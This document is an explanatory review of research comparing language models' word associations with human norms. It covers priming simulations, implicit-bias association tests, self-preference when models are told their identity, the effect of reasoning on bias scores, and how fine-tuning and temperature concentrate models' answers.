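| Model's links missing from the human network | – | 51% | 81% | 24% |

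The last two rows cover only links between words that appear in both networks. Haiku produced few associations, but about three quarters of its links also appear in the human network. Llama3 produced far more links than people did, and most of them do not appear in the human network.

### Simulating semantic priming

People recognise *nurse* as a real word faster if they have just seen *doctor* than if they have just seen *doctrine*. Psychologists call this semantic priming. One explanation is that seeing *doctor* (the prime) activates that word in memory, and the activation spreads along links to related words, so *nurse* (the target) is already partly active when it appears.

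Abramski and colleagues simulated this process with a program called spreadr, which places some activation on the prime. At each step, every active word keeps a share of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the link weights. After a set number of steps, the program records the target's activation.

Suppose that *doctor* has links to *hospital* (weight 50), *nurse* (30) and *patient* (20), and that *hospital* also links to *nurse* (50). The program gives *doctor* 100 units of activation, and each word keeps half of what it has at each step. After one step, *doctor* has 50 units, *hospital* 25, *nurse* 15 and *patient* 10. In the second step, *nurse* keeps 7.5 units and gets 7.5 from *doctor* and 6.25 from *hospital*, for a total of 21.25. *Nurse* therefore receives activation indirectly through *hospital* as well as directly from *doctor*. *Doctrine* has no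 short route to *nurse*, so very little activation would reach *nurse* from *doctrine*.

In the real networks, the starting activation equalled the number of words in the network. The number of steps was twice the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two words furthest apart. Words with many links tend to collect activation whatever the prime is, so Abramski and colleagues rescaled the results to remove this effect.

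They tested 50 targets, each with a related and an unrelated prime, using reaction times from an earlier experiment with people. In all four networks, targets received more activation from related primes than from unrelated ones, with an effect size of 0.870 for the human network and between 0.859 and 0.869 for the models. The human reaction times showed an effect of the same size. People also reacted faster to targets that received more activation, with correlations of −0.63 for the human network, −0.61 for Llama3, −0.62 for Mistral and −0.66 for Haiku.

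The test that produced these closely matched effect sizes was too easy to distinguish between the networks. With 50 targets and the usual formula, the largest possible effect size is 0.870, which a network reaches if every target receives more activation from its related prime. The related pairs include *reef* and *coral*, and *pickle* and *dill*, which almost any sensible table of associations would link.

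The correlations don't require a finer match either. If every related pair had a faster reaction time and a higher activation than every unrelated pair, but activation didn't predict reaction time within either group, the correlation would be −0.75, stronger than any of the four observed. Haiku's network had the strongest correlation even though it lacks 84 per cent of the human links. The validation is therefore good evidence that the models' responses connect closely related words, but it reveals little about the rest of the network.

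### How closely the models match people

Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, ran a more demanding comparison with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They copied 1,061,729 trials by native English speakers from the Small World of Words, covering 12,281 cues. For each trial, they started a new conversation and gave the model the cue and a description of the participant, such as a 33-year-old woman who grew up in Australia, and the model responded with three words.

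They measured how related two words are using a random walk, a calculation that follows links from word to word. Two words can therefore score highly even if neither ever appeared as a response to the other. They compared these scores with people's ratings in three standard collections, MEN, MTurk and SimLex. They also counted how often each word appeared as a response to any cue, and used the count to predict how fast people recognise a word or read it aloud. The table shows each correlation.

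| What the associations predict | Human norms | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of word pairs, MEN | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Ratings of word pairs, MTurk | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Ratings of word pairs, SimLex | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Speed of recognising a word | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| The same, allowing for word frequency | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Speed of reading a word aloud | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

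GPT-4o's associations predicted the ratings about as well as human associations did, which is probably the best evidence for this view among the comparisons with people. In a test of almost 12,000 words, GPT-4o's associations were clearly worse than human ones at predicting speed.

The models' responses were also much less varied than people's. Xiao and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which was about 2.9 bits lower for the models, roughly the difference between choosing among seven equally likely words and always giving the same one. Part of the gap may come from the temperature, which was 1 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. The descriptions of participants didn't make the models' responses vary as real participants' do. For example, people with bachelor's degrees gave more varied responses than people with master's degrees, but neither model reproduced this difference.

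GPT-4o shared 54 of its 100 most common responses with people, and Llama shared 43. *Water* and *money* were common among both people and the models, but *sex* ranked higher among people and *computer* ranked higher among the models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers' controls on vulgar content may explain why the models gave *sex* less often. If so, its lower rank reflects how the developers trained the assistant to behave, and the model may still link *sex* to many of the same cues.

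Agreement also depends on the topic. In *Evaluating language model alignment with free associations*, Wulff, Hussain and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, with about 3.7 million responses from some 80,000 people. They found poor agreement on controversial topics such as religion and nationality, and the model represented some demographic groups, such as men and women, better than others. Their conference abstract does not report how large these differences were. Still, a researcher studying associations with religion can't assume that a good match across thousands of everyday words will hold for religious cues.

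Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar mixture when they compared people with the three models used in the LLM World of Words. The words came from theories of personality, stereotypes and morality. The human and model networks both had a small-world structure, in which words form tight clusters but short paths connect most of the network. Their clusters shared more words than chance would produce. However, the networks as a whole shared fewer than half of their words, and human associations better predicted ratings of how pleasant or concrete a word is.

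In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) studied emotional words in Slovenian, which has about two million speakers. They took the 20 most positive and 20 most negative cues from the Slovenian Small World of Words and collected associations from three models: Llama 3.3 70B (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and GaMS-9B, which had extra training in Slovenian. Claude's responses overlapped with people's by 23 per cent, Llama's by 18 per cent and GaMS's by 14 per cent. The overlap between two groups of people is usually no more than 40 per cent, so these scores are better than they look.

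The models' responses also tended to exaggerate the emotion of the cue. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), people's responses to the negative cues averaged 0.37, compared with 0.29 for Llama and Claude and 0.25 for GaMS. Vintar and Javoršek think this may be because people often respond with an opposite, such as *life* for *death*, and the models almost never do. People also made jokes and rhymes. One response to *truth* was a rhyme, the Slovenian for "no diaper", and one person responded to *death* by asking why bananas are yellow.

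Vintar and Javoršek warn that 40 cues are too few to generalise from. The overlap figures are consistent with counts out of 120, or three words for each cue. If so, Claude's lead over GaMS would be only 11 words.

### Whether the match could have another cause

Writers often mention doctors and nurses together because doctors and nurses work together. A person can learn this connection by visiting a hospital, while a model learns it from text, but both may respond to *doctor* with *nurse*. The shared response alone therefore doesn't show that the model organises meanings as people do. Yao and colleagues' simple word counts already suggested this. It also doesn't undermine the claim that associations show which words a model relates, since a text-trained model has to learn those relations from text.

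The models may also have learned from the norms themselves. Both the South Florida norms and the Small World of Words were public before developers trained any of these models. If a model's training data included a table listing *beer* as the top response to *brewery*, its own response of *beer* might partly be recall. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, call this data contamination. They point out that outsiders can't rule it out for commercial models, or for models such as Llama, whose developers publish the trained model but not the training data. In the paper's 2025 preprint, they recommend searching the training data of fully open models, or testing models on human data that is very unlikely to be in their training data.

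The best evidence against recall comes from word ratings. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, asked three GPT models and a Gemini model to rate 390 words on 11 properties, such as how pleasant or concrete they are. The published human averages have several decimal places, but the models mostly gave whole or half numbers, even though the prompt invited decimals. Only the average of ten ratings came close to the human figure. The models also agreed less with people on ambiguous properties, such as dominance. This is easier to explain if the models were generalising from language than if they were recalling a table. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* reaches a similar conclusion for GPT-4, partly by using ratings that appeared after its training.

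Association norms could still be different, because a top response is a single word and may be easier to memorise than a decimal. In *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B further on individual responses from the Small World of Words, then tested it on held-back cues and on new, unpublished human data. The most common human response typically ranked third in the original model and first after the extra training. If the original model had already memorised the norms, it should have had much less room to improve. But a rank of third is also compatible with partial recall. A more direct test would compare the original model's agreement with people on published and unpublished cues of similar difficulty. If agreement were equally good for both, recall of the norms would be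 an unlikely explanation for it.

Even without contamination, similar responses can come from different internal organisation. Zhang and Ma regard this as a central risk when researchers use a model in place of people. A program that only looked up responses in a list taken from the Small World of Words would pass the priming test, because activation spread through a network that the researchers had built from the responses, not through the language model itself.

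Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model for associations, as they did, may test how it interprets the request as well as how it relates the words. They tried using the model's probabilities instead, but many of the most likely tokens were fragments such as *un* and *ther*, which they couldn't easily match with human responses. Researchers such as Schiekiera and colleagues have since compared associations directly with hidden states.

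Abramski and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the objection about internal organisation. They describe language models as systems without an explicit semantic memory, and treat the network as a way to study a model's knowledge, whatever form it takes internally. Psychologists also have to infer a person's semantic network from responses, because they can't observe it directly. On this weaker reading, the networks don't need to resemble human ones, and the differences may be more useful than the similarities, for example in a study of bias.

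However, human norms also predict what people do in other tasks. The equivalent for a language model would be to show that its associations predict what the same model does in other tasks. Abramski and colleagues tested the models' networks against human reaction times, so their validation measured how well the models' associations predict human behaviour.

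## The view that associations reveal bias that direct questions miss

Developers train chat assistants to reject stereotypes, so direct questions about social groups often reveal little bias. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions about people from different groups. When a question left out the facts needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that the model still associated the groups with stereotypes, and that a word association test would reveal this.

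The idea comes from research on people, who may sincerely reject a prejudice and still associate a group with something bad.

### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into categories. In one round, a person presses the left key for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. If the person sorts *tulip* faster in the first round, researchers take this as a sign that the person closely associates flowers with pleasantness. The score is the difference in average response time between the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of the person's response times, and runs from −2 to 2. To measure bias, researchers replace flowers and insects with two social groups.

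Psychologists disagree about what the score measures. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026), researchers traditionally took it to measure unconscious personal attitudes. A newer account is that it reflects what people have learned about which things tend to occur together, whatever they believe about those things. Scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report, and researchers still dispute how well the scores predict discrimination. The newer account is easier to apply to a language model, which also learns from which words occur together.

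### The LLM Word Association Test

A language model has no reaction time comparable to a person's, so Bai and colleagues measured its choices instead. Their prompt gives the model two names, such as *Julia* and *Ben*, and a shuffled list of words, half about home and half about work. The task is a forced choice in which each word is a cue, and the model has to write one of the two names next to it.

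The association score for one completed list is

score = (share of home words given to Julia) + (share of work words given to Ben) − 1

Suppose the list has seven words of each kind, and the model gives Julia five of the home words and Ben six of the work words. The score is 5/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.57. A model that follows the stereotype for every word scores 1, and one that reverses it every time scores −1. A score of 0 means the choice of name did not depend on the kind of word, as when a model writes *Julia* next to all 14 words.

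Anyone who reuses the score should check which version of the formula they have. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, while the paper's worked example divides by the number of words in each category, as above. If Julia gets three of the seven home words and Ben gets six of the seven work words, the category version gives 0.29 and the printed formula gives 0.35. The printed formula is also undefined if either name receives no words. Apsel and Jones use the category version.

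Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, three sizes of Llama 2 and the small model Alpaca. The main tests ended in May 2024, and developers have since replaced all eight with newer models. Averaged over the models, bias was statistically significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. (Apsel and Jones put the number at 15 in the version published in a journal in 2025.) Larger models tended to have higher scores.

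Race produced the highest scores. In one response, GPT-4 paired *white* with all eight positive words and *black* with all eight negative ones. But *black* and *white* are also colours, and English uses *dark* and *black* in many negative phrases that have nothing to do with people. The scores were lower when the prompt used names of African or Arab origin instead, and there was no bias for names of Asian or Hispanic origin. The results for names are therefore better evidence of racial bias than the results for colour words.

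Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, used the same test with the words *cisgender* and *transgender*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the association test most of them gave more of the negative words to *transgender*. This pattern was most consistent for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

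This gap between direct answers and associations is the main evidence for the view, but part of it may come from the response options. GPT-4 could answer the earlier questions with "not enough info", whereas the association test requires a name for every word, even from a model that would pick neither name if it could.

### Whether the score predicts decisions

Bai and colleagues also designed a decision task for each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then recommends one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. In another, it assigns one job candidate to an executive post and another to a secretarial one. The models' decisions tended to follow the stereotypes, but less strongly than their word choices did. GPT-4 more often gave lower-status jobs to candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab names.

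The bias was much weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. The model always agreed that female students should study humanities, and was almost as willing to recommend science to them. Bai and colleagues had expected this, because research on people suggests that biased associations matter most when someone has to choose between two candidates.

The test of whether the association score predicts decisions used only GPT-4. A one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If the chance of a biased decision were 50 per cent at a score of 0, it would be about 73 per cent at a score of 1. The link was stronger for some social categories than for others. It was also stronger than the link between decisions and a measure based on embeddings, although those embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model.

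One problem with this test is that GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt. Bai and colleagues wanted to pair each score with a decision, as a psychologist would compare two measurements of the same person. But the first answer was still in the prompt when the model made its decision. A model that has just written *Julia* next to *wedding* may give her the wedding workshop partly because that matches its earlier answer. The result shows that two answers in the same conversation tend to agree, which is a weaker finding than scores from one session predicting decisions in another.

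Hirsch and colleagues ran the two tasks separately. They asked each model to give a medical appointment to one of two patients, one cisgender and one transgender, and presented every pair in both orders. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, but the OpenAI and Google models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests and mental health care. A general association between *transgender* and negative words would not predict this pattern. The models seem to have relied on more specific assumptions about which patients need which services. The differences shrank when both patients had equally urgent symptoms.

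A model's association scores can also differ from its decisions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) cites a case in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in the word task but did not systematically prefer men when choosing candidates for those jobs.

### Looking for bias in free associations

Forced-choice tests make the model choose between two groups. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) avoids this by using free associations. It takes the human network and the three model networks from the LLM World of Words and measures how closely each connects social groups with stereotyped words.

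For gender, they placed activation on *woman* and let it spread through the network, as in the earlier simulation of priming, then did the same with *man*. If *doctor* ended up with 0.2 units from *woman* and 0.3 from *man*, the network would connect *doctor* more closely with men. They used five pairs of words, such as *mother* and *father*, and 50 adjectives, half stereotypes of women (*compassionate*) and half of men (*forceful*).

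All four networks showed gender stereotypes, which were strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's. There were exceptions, such as *courageous*, which Haiku's network linked more closely to *female* than to *male*. In the human network, many of the words on the paths between *feminine* and *forceful* had to do with sex, but none did in Haiku's. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that two other models gave *sex* as a response less often than people do.

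A second analysis compared how pleasant the words near each group were. *African* had relatively negative associations in all four networks. *Muslim* had more positive associations than *christian* in the Mistral and Llama3 networks, but less positive ones among people. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for a bias against Muslims, but they did not test this.

Their third analysis, of emotions towards US political parties, depended on which of two common methods they used to adjust for well-connected words. With one, the human network linked all eight emotions, including joy and sadness, more strongly to *republican* than to *democrat*. With the other, it linked joy more strongly to *democrat* and sadness more strongly to *republican*. Abramski and colleagues chose the second method because its results agreed with a theory in which joy and sadness are opposites.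 They disclosed this reason and reported both sets of results, but the emotion results are weak evidence because they chose the method partly for the results it gave. The patterns for gender and for pleasantness were similar with either method.

The network method has two advantages over forced choice. It applies the same measure to people and models, and it never gives the model a pair of groups to sort words into. Its main weakness, which Abramski and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows how well these networks predict what a model does outside the test.

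### Models that favour their own names

The forced-choice test can compare any two names, including those of language models. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to assign positive and negative words to their own name or a competitor's. On the companies' public websites, all three models made between 87 and 98 per cent of the choices in their own favour, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

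The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API instead of the website, and the preference disappeared. They suspected that the website's hidden instructions tell the model it is ChatGPT, while the API version had no such information. So they added one line to the instructions telling the model which model it was, correctly in some trials and with the competitor's name in others.

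| Condition for GPT-4o | Choices favouring GPT over Gemini | Choices favouring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98% | 90% |
| API, no identity given | 53% | 51% |
| API, "You are ChatGPT" | 94% | 91% |
| API, named as the competitor | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Other models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, also preferred themselves when the instructions gave their true identity, and this preference weakened or reversed when the instructions gave a false one. The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model that Lehr and colleagues made up. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT, so the name alone did not explain the effect.

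Lehr and colleagues conclude that models associate themselves with good things, and that the instructions determine what counts as "themselves". But a model told it is ChatGPT may simply be playing the part. To test this, they added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which made almost no difference. However, the prompt still told the model it was ChatGPT, so it may have kept playing the part. The experiments do rule out a fixed preference in GPT-4o for OpenAI's product, because one sentence reversed the preference.

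The identity line also affected decisions made in separate conversations. GPT-4o rated otherwise similar job candidates, one who had praised GPT and one who had praised Gemini, on a 7-point scale. When told that it was ChatGPT, it gave the first an average rating of 5.17 and the second 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The identity line had a statistically significant effect in 11 of 12 such comparisons, which covered job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point, far smaller than those in the word task.

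### What happens when a model reasons first

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones tested whether this changes the association score, using 15 of the stereotypes from Bai and colleagues' study and running each test 50 times.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
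| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first column shows that the bias in the 2024 results was still present in models that companies offered in 2025. The average score was more than two thirds lower with reasoning for Claude and in the OpenAI comparison, but hardly changed for Gemini or Llama. The Claude result is more informative than the OpenAI one because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas OpenAI's o3 differs from GPT-4.1 in other ways that could also have lowered the score.

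The effect also varied by topic. It was largest for the association between race and guilt and close to zero for skin tone, where words such as *dark* and *light* have many meanings unrelated to people.

Apsel and Jones tested whether the drop for social stereotypes occurred because reasoning weakens associations in general. They used neutral words that usually appear with good or bad ones. *Cause*, for example, tends to come before words like *damage*, and *restore* before words like *peace*. Reasoning did not significantly change how the models matched such words with positive and negative ones, and the GPT and Claude scores rose slightly. This part of the study had only one topic instead of 15, so it could have missed a small effect, but it should have shown a drop as large as the one for stereotypes.

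Apsel and Jones think that reasoning may bring in the values that developers emphasise in training. If so, a model might recognise a racial stereotype in a list and avoid it, but have no reason to avoid matching *cause* with negative words. They did not analyse the models' written reasoning, so this remains a guess. The lower scores may mean that the model would treat people more fairly, or only that it does better on this test.

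### Giving the same kind of test to people

Bai and colleagues based their test on one that uses people's reaction times, but theirs has no time pressure. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what Bai and colleagues' test would measure if people took it, in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*.

Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that developed in cities with many migrants. It borrows words from languages such as Sranan, which is spoken in Suriname. For example, *doekoe* means money. Oldenhof and colleagues first gave 83 Dutch speakers a standard Implicit Association Test with six Straattaal words, their standard Dutch equivalents, and names that suggested a migration background or the lack of one. The average score was 0.99 on the scale from −2 to 2, a strong association between Straattaal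 and migration.

They then gave seven models the word association test, using 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents. Each model assigned each word to one of two names, such as *Ayoub* or *Dennis*. A positive score means the model gave more Straattaal words to names like *Ayoub* and more standard Dutch words to names like *Dennis*.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 |
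| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

Finally, they gave 40 other Dutch speakers an untimed online version of the same task, in the style of a paper-and-pencil test. Each person completed it four times, each time with six Straattaal words and six standard Dutch ones. The average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 tests, the person assigned every Straattaal word to the name that suggested a migration background and every standard Dutch word to the other name.

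Oldenhof and colleagues think many participants noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them by category, instead of responding to each word separately. That would be a deliberate strategy, whereas the Implicit Association Test is supposed to capture automatic associations. In half the tests, the instructions named the two kinds of word and the two groups of people, but this did not change the average score. People may not have needed the labels because they had already worked out the categories. If the task doesn't capture automatic associations in people, a high score from a model is not evidence of an implicit attitude either.

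This is a serious challenge to the usual interpretation, but the evidence for it is limited. The task used only six word pairs, which the researchers chose partly because people easily recognise them as Straattaal or standard Dutch. Participants might have found it harder to sort all 75 pairs by category. So many people got the maximum score that the test could hardly distinguish between them, and this ceiling effect could also explain why the labels made no difference.

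Perfect sorting doesn't prove that people sorted deliberately, either. Someone who automatically associated every Straattaal word with *Ayoub* would give the same answers. The researchers could have checked for a strategy by timing the responses or asking participants how they had chosen. They suggest that the task mainly measures the attitudes people would report openly, but participants' scores did not correlate significantly with their direct ratings of Straattaal. The ceiling effect may also explain the lack of a significant correlation.

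Above all, the experiment doesn't directly show how models do the task. Models might sort by category too, since they receive the whole list at once and can use their earlier answers as they write. But their answers varied more across words and prompts than people's did, and naming the categories raised their scores considerably. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest the variation may mean that models respond more to individual words. Some of it may also come from unfamiliar vocabulary. Even GPT-5.1, the best of the models at defining Straattaal words, correctly defined only 36 per cent of a longer list of 228.

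### A significant score can be very small

Qwen3's average of 0.05 was significantly different from zero (p < 0.001). An average that far from zero would be very unlikely if the true average were zero, but the association could still be weak.

The score is easier to judge as a number of words. Each list had 150 words, so a model that ignored the categories would assign about 75 of them in line with the stereotype. A score of 0.05 corresponds to about 79 words, only four more, and Claude's score of 0.87 corresponds to about 140, yet both results have p-values below 0.001.

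Such a small difference can be statistically significant because there were many responses. The published figures imply that Qwen3's average comes from more than a thousand completed lists, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.07. That calculation treats the lists as independent, although they all use the same 75 word pairs and six prompt templates. As with any cue list, the uncertainty would be greater for a claim about Straattaal in general.

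Effect sizes can also mislead if they depend on how much the responses vary. Lehr and colleagues report an effect size of −46.6, on a scale where psychologists usually call 0.8 large, from a test in which GPT-4o was told that it was Claude. The model assigned words about itself to *Claude* almost every time, and dividing by so little variation makes the effect size enormous. The share of words assigned to *Claude* is more informative.

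### Indirect measures and implicit attitudes

Calling the LLM Word Association Test a measure of implicit bias makes two claims, that the test is indirect and that the bias is implicit. A measure is indirect if its questions do not openly mention the attitude it is meant to reveal. An attitude is implicit if it comes from automatic processing. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that an indirect measure does not necessarily capture an implicit attitude, because people can think carefully about their answers to an indirect question. The word association test is indirect, since its prompts are about words and names and do not mention bias. It is unknown whether it measures anything implicit in people, and for models it is unclear what "automatic" would mean. Apsel and Jones's reasoning experiment does not clearly separate automatic from deliberate answers, because the two conditions gave nearly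 the same scores in two of the four comparisons.

Bai and colleagues can accept most of this. They state that an indirect measurement implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states, in models or in people, and they recommend using the score to find areas that need further investigation. A company that wants to know whether its hiring assistant favours men needs a test that detects a problem direct questions miss, and evidence that the problem also appears in hiring decisions. It can get both without a theory of automatic processing. Bai and colleagues add that a score of zero isn't necessarily desirable, since it may mean that the model cannot recognise a stereotype.

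For Straattaal, the association test mostly didn't reveal anything that a direct question missed. Oldenhof and colleagues also asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they associated each kind of Dutch with a migration background. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 rated Straattaal about 50 points higher than standard Dutch, close to the 45-point difference among people. Only Gemma 3 12B fitted the pattern of a bias that direct questions miss, because it rated the two almost equally but scored 0.48 in the association test.

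Straattaal may be an unusual case, because the association is partly a fact about the language, and a model can say who tends to speak it without expressing a prejudice. Developers therefore have less reason to train models to deny it than to deny that women are bad managers. The results of Hirsch and colleagues better illustrate a gap between direct answers and associations. But their direct question and word task differed in wording and in the answers they allowed, so the gap could reflect either a hidden bias or how each prompt was set up.

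## The view that associations show how a model answers a particular prompt

The formula for association strength, p(r|c), includes only a response and a cue, but the count also depends on the model, the instruction and the sampling settings. A fuller version would be p(r | c, model, instruction, settings). On the third view, the counts describe only this combination. *Beer* may be a model's most common response to *brewery* because the model closely relates the two words, or because training has made *beer* its default answer to requests like this one. The instructions can matter a great deal. In Lehr and colleagues' experiment, one line about the model's identity reversed its preference.

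### The same name a hundred times

Models sometimes favour one answer so strongly that repeated sampling produces nothing else. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models to choose a male first name at random. Claude Opus 4.5 answered *Marcus* in all 100 separate requests. In another set of trials, Smith put a new string of 32 random characters before each request, and the model answered *Marcus* all 111 times.

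All other names together have a probability of at most about 3 per cent under the first prompt, calculated as before by dividing 3 by the number of samples. This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 connects *Marcus* with men more closely than *James* or *David*.

The most common name also changed with the wording. In a longer prompt, Smith asked for a name from any culture and any period, chosen as if every name were equally likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most common male name changed from *Marcus* (26 per cent) to *Hiroshi* (20 per cent), and its most common female name from *Emma* (8 per cent) to *Amara* (48 per cent). Its answers became less varied overall, although the longer prompt was meant to make them more varied. With one version of that prompt, all 105 answers were *Amara*.

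### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether different models favour the same answers. The October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations, at a requested temperature of 1.

In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80 per cent of answers across all the models were the same. *Oak* made up 95 per cent of answers for trees, and *hammer* made up 95 per cent for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 per cent. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46 per cent of the answers were *serendipity*.

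Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unusual it is among the other models' answers:

surprisal = −log₂[(n + 1) ÷ (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers to that prompt. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to the tree prompt, 790 of them *oak*, and there were ten different answers in all. A model that answers *oak* scores −log₂(791 ÷ 842), or 0.09 bits. A model that answers with a tree no other model gave scores −log₂(1 ÷ 842), or 9.7 bits. Adding 1 to the count keeps the second score from being infinite.

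A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that kept answering *Marcus*, to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. A low score means that a model tends to give the same answers as other models, not that it repeats itself. Claude Fable 5, for example, named *gouda* all eight times it was asked for a cheese, but that answer was unusual among the models.

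Parikh also compared the models with people in 20 categories, using norms in which American students listed members of each category. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's first answers. *Orange* was the first fruit named by 14 per cent of people, but it accounted for only 3 of 828 model answers. The models surely have information that an orange is a fruit, so the rarity of that answer is poor evidence that they connect the two only weakly.

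Naming a member of a category is a narrower task than free association. "Name a tree" allows only kinds of tree, while the cue *tree* can also lead to *leaf*, *forest* or *green*. Schiekiera and colleagues did not restrict how responses in their free association task related to the cue. The census percentages therefore don't measure association strength. They show how concentrated one-word answers can become, which is a reason to check for similar concentration in an association test.

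### What training adds

Some developers publish copies of a model from successive stages of training, so Parikh could test when the common answers appear. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, surprisal was 5.88 bits in the base model, which had only learned to continue text. It fell to 2.44 bits after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of requests and good answers. Two later stages lowered it only to 2.15. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest drop in the other two model series that had copies from intermediate stages.

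Part of that drop comes from the model learning to answer a request at all. To separate the two effects, Parikh took about six common answers per category and compared the probabilities that each base model gave them. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share.

An experiment with metaphors suggests the same thing. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base model on just under 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time, a river was still the most common answer, at 48 per cent. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a model's favourite answer but not introduce one. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the model did adopt the sandwich metaphor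 once the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

*Serendipity* also seems to have become a favourite during later training. The OLMo 3.1 base model never produced it in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word", but it made up 14 per cent of valid answers after fine-tuning. Parikh found that an artificial random-word tool in the fine-tuning data returned *serendipity* more often than any other word, though this is only a correlation. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base had different favourites in 40 of the 96 categories. Later training can therefore change which answer is most common, though it usually strengthens a preference the base model already had. Favourites introduced by later training are a bigger problem for someone who wants to study word meanings, but counts from a finished assistant don't distinguish them from favourites the base model already had.

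### How temperature changes diversity and typicality

Rodriguez and colleagues measured the effect of temperature in a real association task. They gave 490 cues from the Small World of Words to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, 100 times each at four temperatures. The models answered with three words each time, and the main analysis used the first.

They measured diversity by the number of different responses to a cue. For typicality, they took the share of people who gave a response, subtracted the average share across the human responses to that cue, and divided by the standard deviation. They then averaged these scores over the model's responses. Human responses had an average diversity of 38.4 per cue and an average typicality of 1.67.

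| Temperature | Different responses: Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Typicality: Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.62 | 2.07 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 2.56 |
| 1.5 | 24.6 | 16.5 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 27.5 | 2.6 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 2.47 |

Higher temperatures produced more varied but less typical responses. No setting matched people on both measures. At a temperature of 2, Mistral's responses were nearly as varied as people's, but many were words that few or no people had given.

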